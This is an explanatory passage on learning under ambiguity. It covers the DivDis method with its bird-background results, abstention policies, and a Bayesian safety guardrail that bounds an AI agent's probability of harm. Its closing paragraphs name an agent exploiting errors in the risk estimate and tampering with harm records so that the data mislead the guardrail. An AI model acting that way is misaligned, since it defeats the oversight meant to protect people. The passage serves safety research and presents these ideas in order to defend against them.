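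Lee and colleagues don't simply reward heads for making opposite predictions, because a head that always reverses another may rely on the same features. In a test with points in a plane, 20 linear heads spread over the whole range of lines that fitted the data. In a three-dimensional version, separately trained networks all used a similar mix of the inputs, while the DivDis heads relied on different inputs.

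Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with an ordinary ensemble of two networks on pictures of birds. In the training pictures, water birds always appeared on water and land birds always on land. On the worst combination of bird and background, the ensemble's accuracy was 34.8% and DivDis's was 82.4%. Using extra labels to pick the better of the ensemble's two networks raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, apparently because both had learned the background. With four extra labels, DivDis also beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

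The method depends on unlabelled examples that break the pattern. If those examples also showed only cows on grass and camels on sand, a classifier that went by the animal and one that went by the background would agree on all of them. Results varied between tasks. On photographs of celebrities, DivDis scored 55% on the worst group. An older method scored 81% when its settings were chosen using information about the groups, and 41% without that information.

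DivDis finds possible explanations of the labelled data but doesn't estimate how probable each one is, as a posterior would. Disagreement between two heads shows only that the labelled data don't settle which is right.

### Deciding before the data arrive

When a decision can't wait for another label, a learner can answer only if all the models that fit the data agree, and abstain otherwise. In the number line example, a learner that uses only thresholds would abstain between 2 and 5, but one that uses two intervals would abstain on every unseen point. If the labels are correct and the true rule is in the class, such a learner never makes a mistake, but it answers less often when the class is richer.

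Posterior weights allow a less extreme policy. If an error is ten times as bad as abstaining, the learner should answer whenever the probability of an error is below 10%. At 5.5, with two intervals, about 4% of the weight is on "negative", so the learner would answer "positive". At 3, a third of the thresholds give a different label from the rest, so it would abstain.

Bengio and colleagues apply this idea to an AI system that proposes actions. A separate program, the guardrail, rejects an action if its probability of causing harm might be too high. They assume that one of the rival theories about the world is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' estimates of that probability can hide a correct warning from a minority of them. The highest estimate is a safe upper bound, but using it could let a single implausible theory block every action.

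Their compromise takes the highest estimate among plausible theories. Theories are ranked from most to least probable, and one counts as plausible if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. The table gives an example with three theories.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Share of combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 100% |
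| B | 8% | 5% | 8.2% |
| C | 2% | 60% | 2% |

The averaged probability of harm is 1.7%. With α = 0.05, A and B count as plausible, and the bound is 5%. With α = 0.01, C counts too, and the bound rises to 60%. A guardrail that rejects any action with a probability of harm above 3% would allow this one if it used the average, but reject it if it used either bound.

If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the plausible set and the bound never falls below the true probability of harm. This holds even if the examples aren't independent. The proof uses the fact that unlucky data can reduce the true theory's weight, but the probability that the weight ever falls below δ times its prior value is at most δ.

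For a prior weight of 10% and δ = 5%, α must be below 0.005. If a richer class spreads the same prior over 1,000 times as many theories, α must be 1,000 times smaller. Less probable theories then count as plausible, so the guardrail tends to become more cautious.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial problem in which an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Ten unknown bits determined the rewards, so there were 1,024 possible theories, and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed similarly to the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

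The guarantee assumes that the true theory has some prior weight, that the guardrail can calculate the posterior, and that someone has specified what counts as harm. Each of these conditions is hard to meet for a powerful AI system. An approximate posterior could miss the dangerous theory, much as an ensemble can miss a group of solutions. Bengio and colleagues also list open problems, including how to limit excessive caution and how to stop the agent from exploiting errors in the risk estimate.

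Data can't resolve the ambiguity between a theory that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when the system's records show harm. Both make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, like the two values of Young's hidden bit at input 0. If an agent tampers with the records, the resulting data even favour the wrong theory. With a small enough α, however, both theories very probably remain in the plausible set until the records first fail. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.
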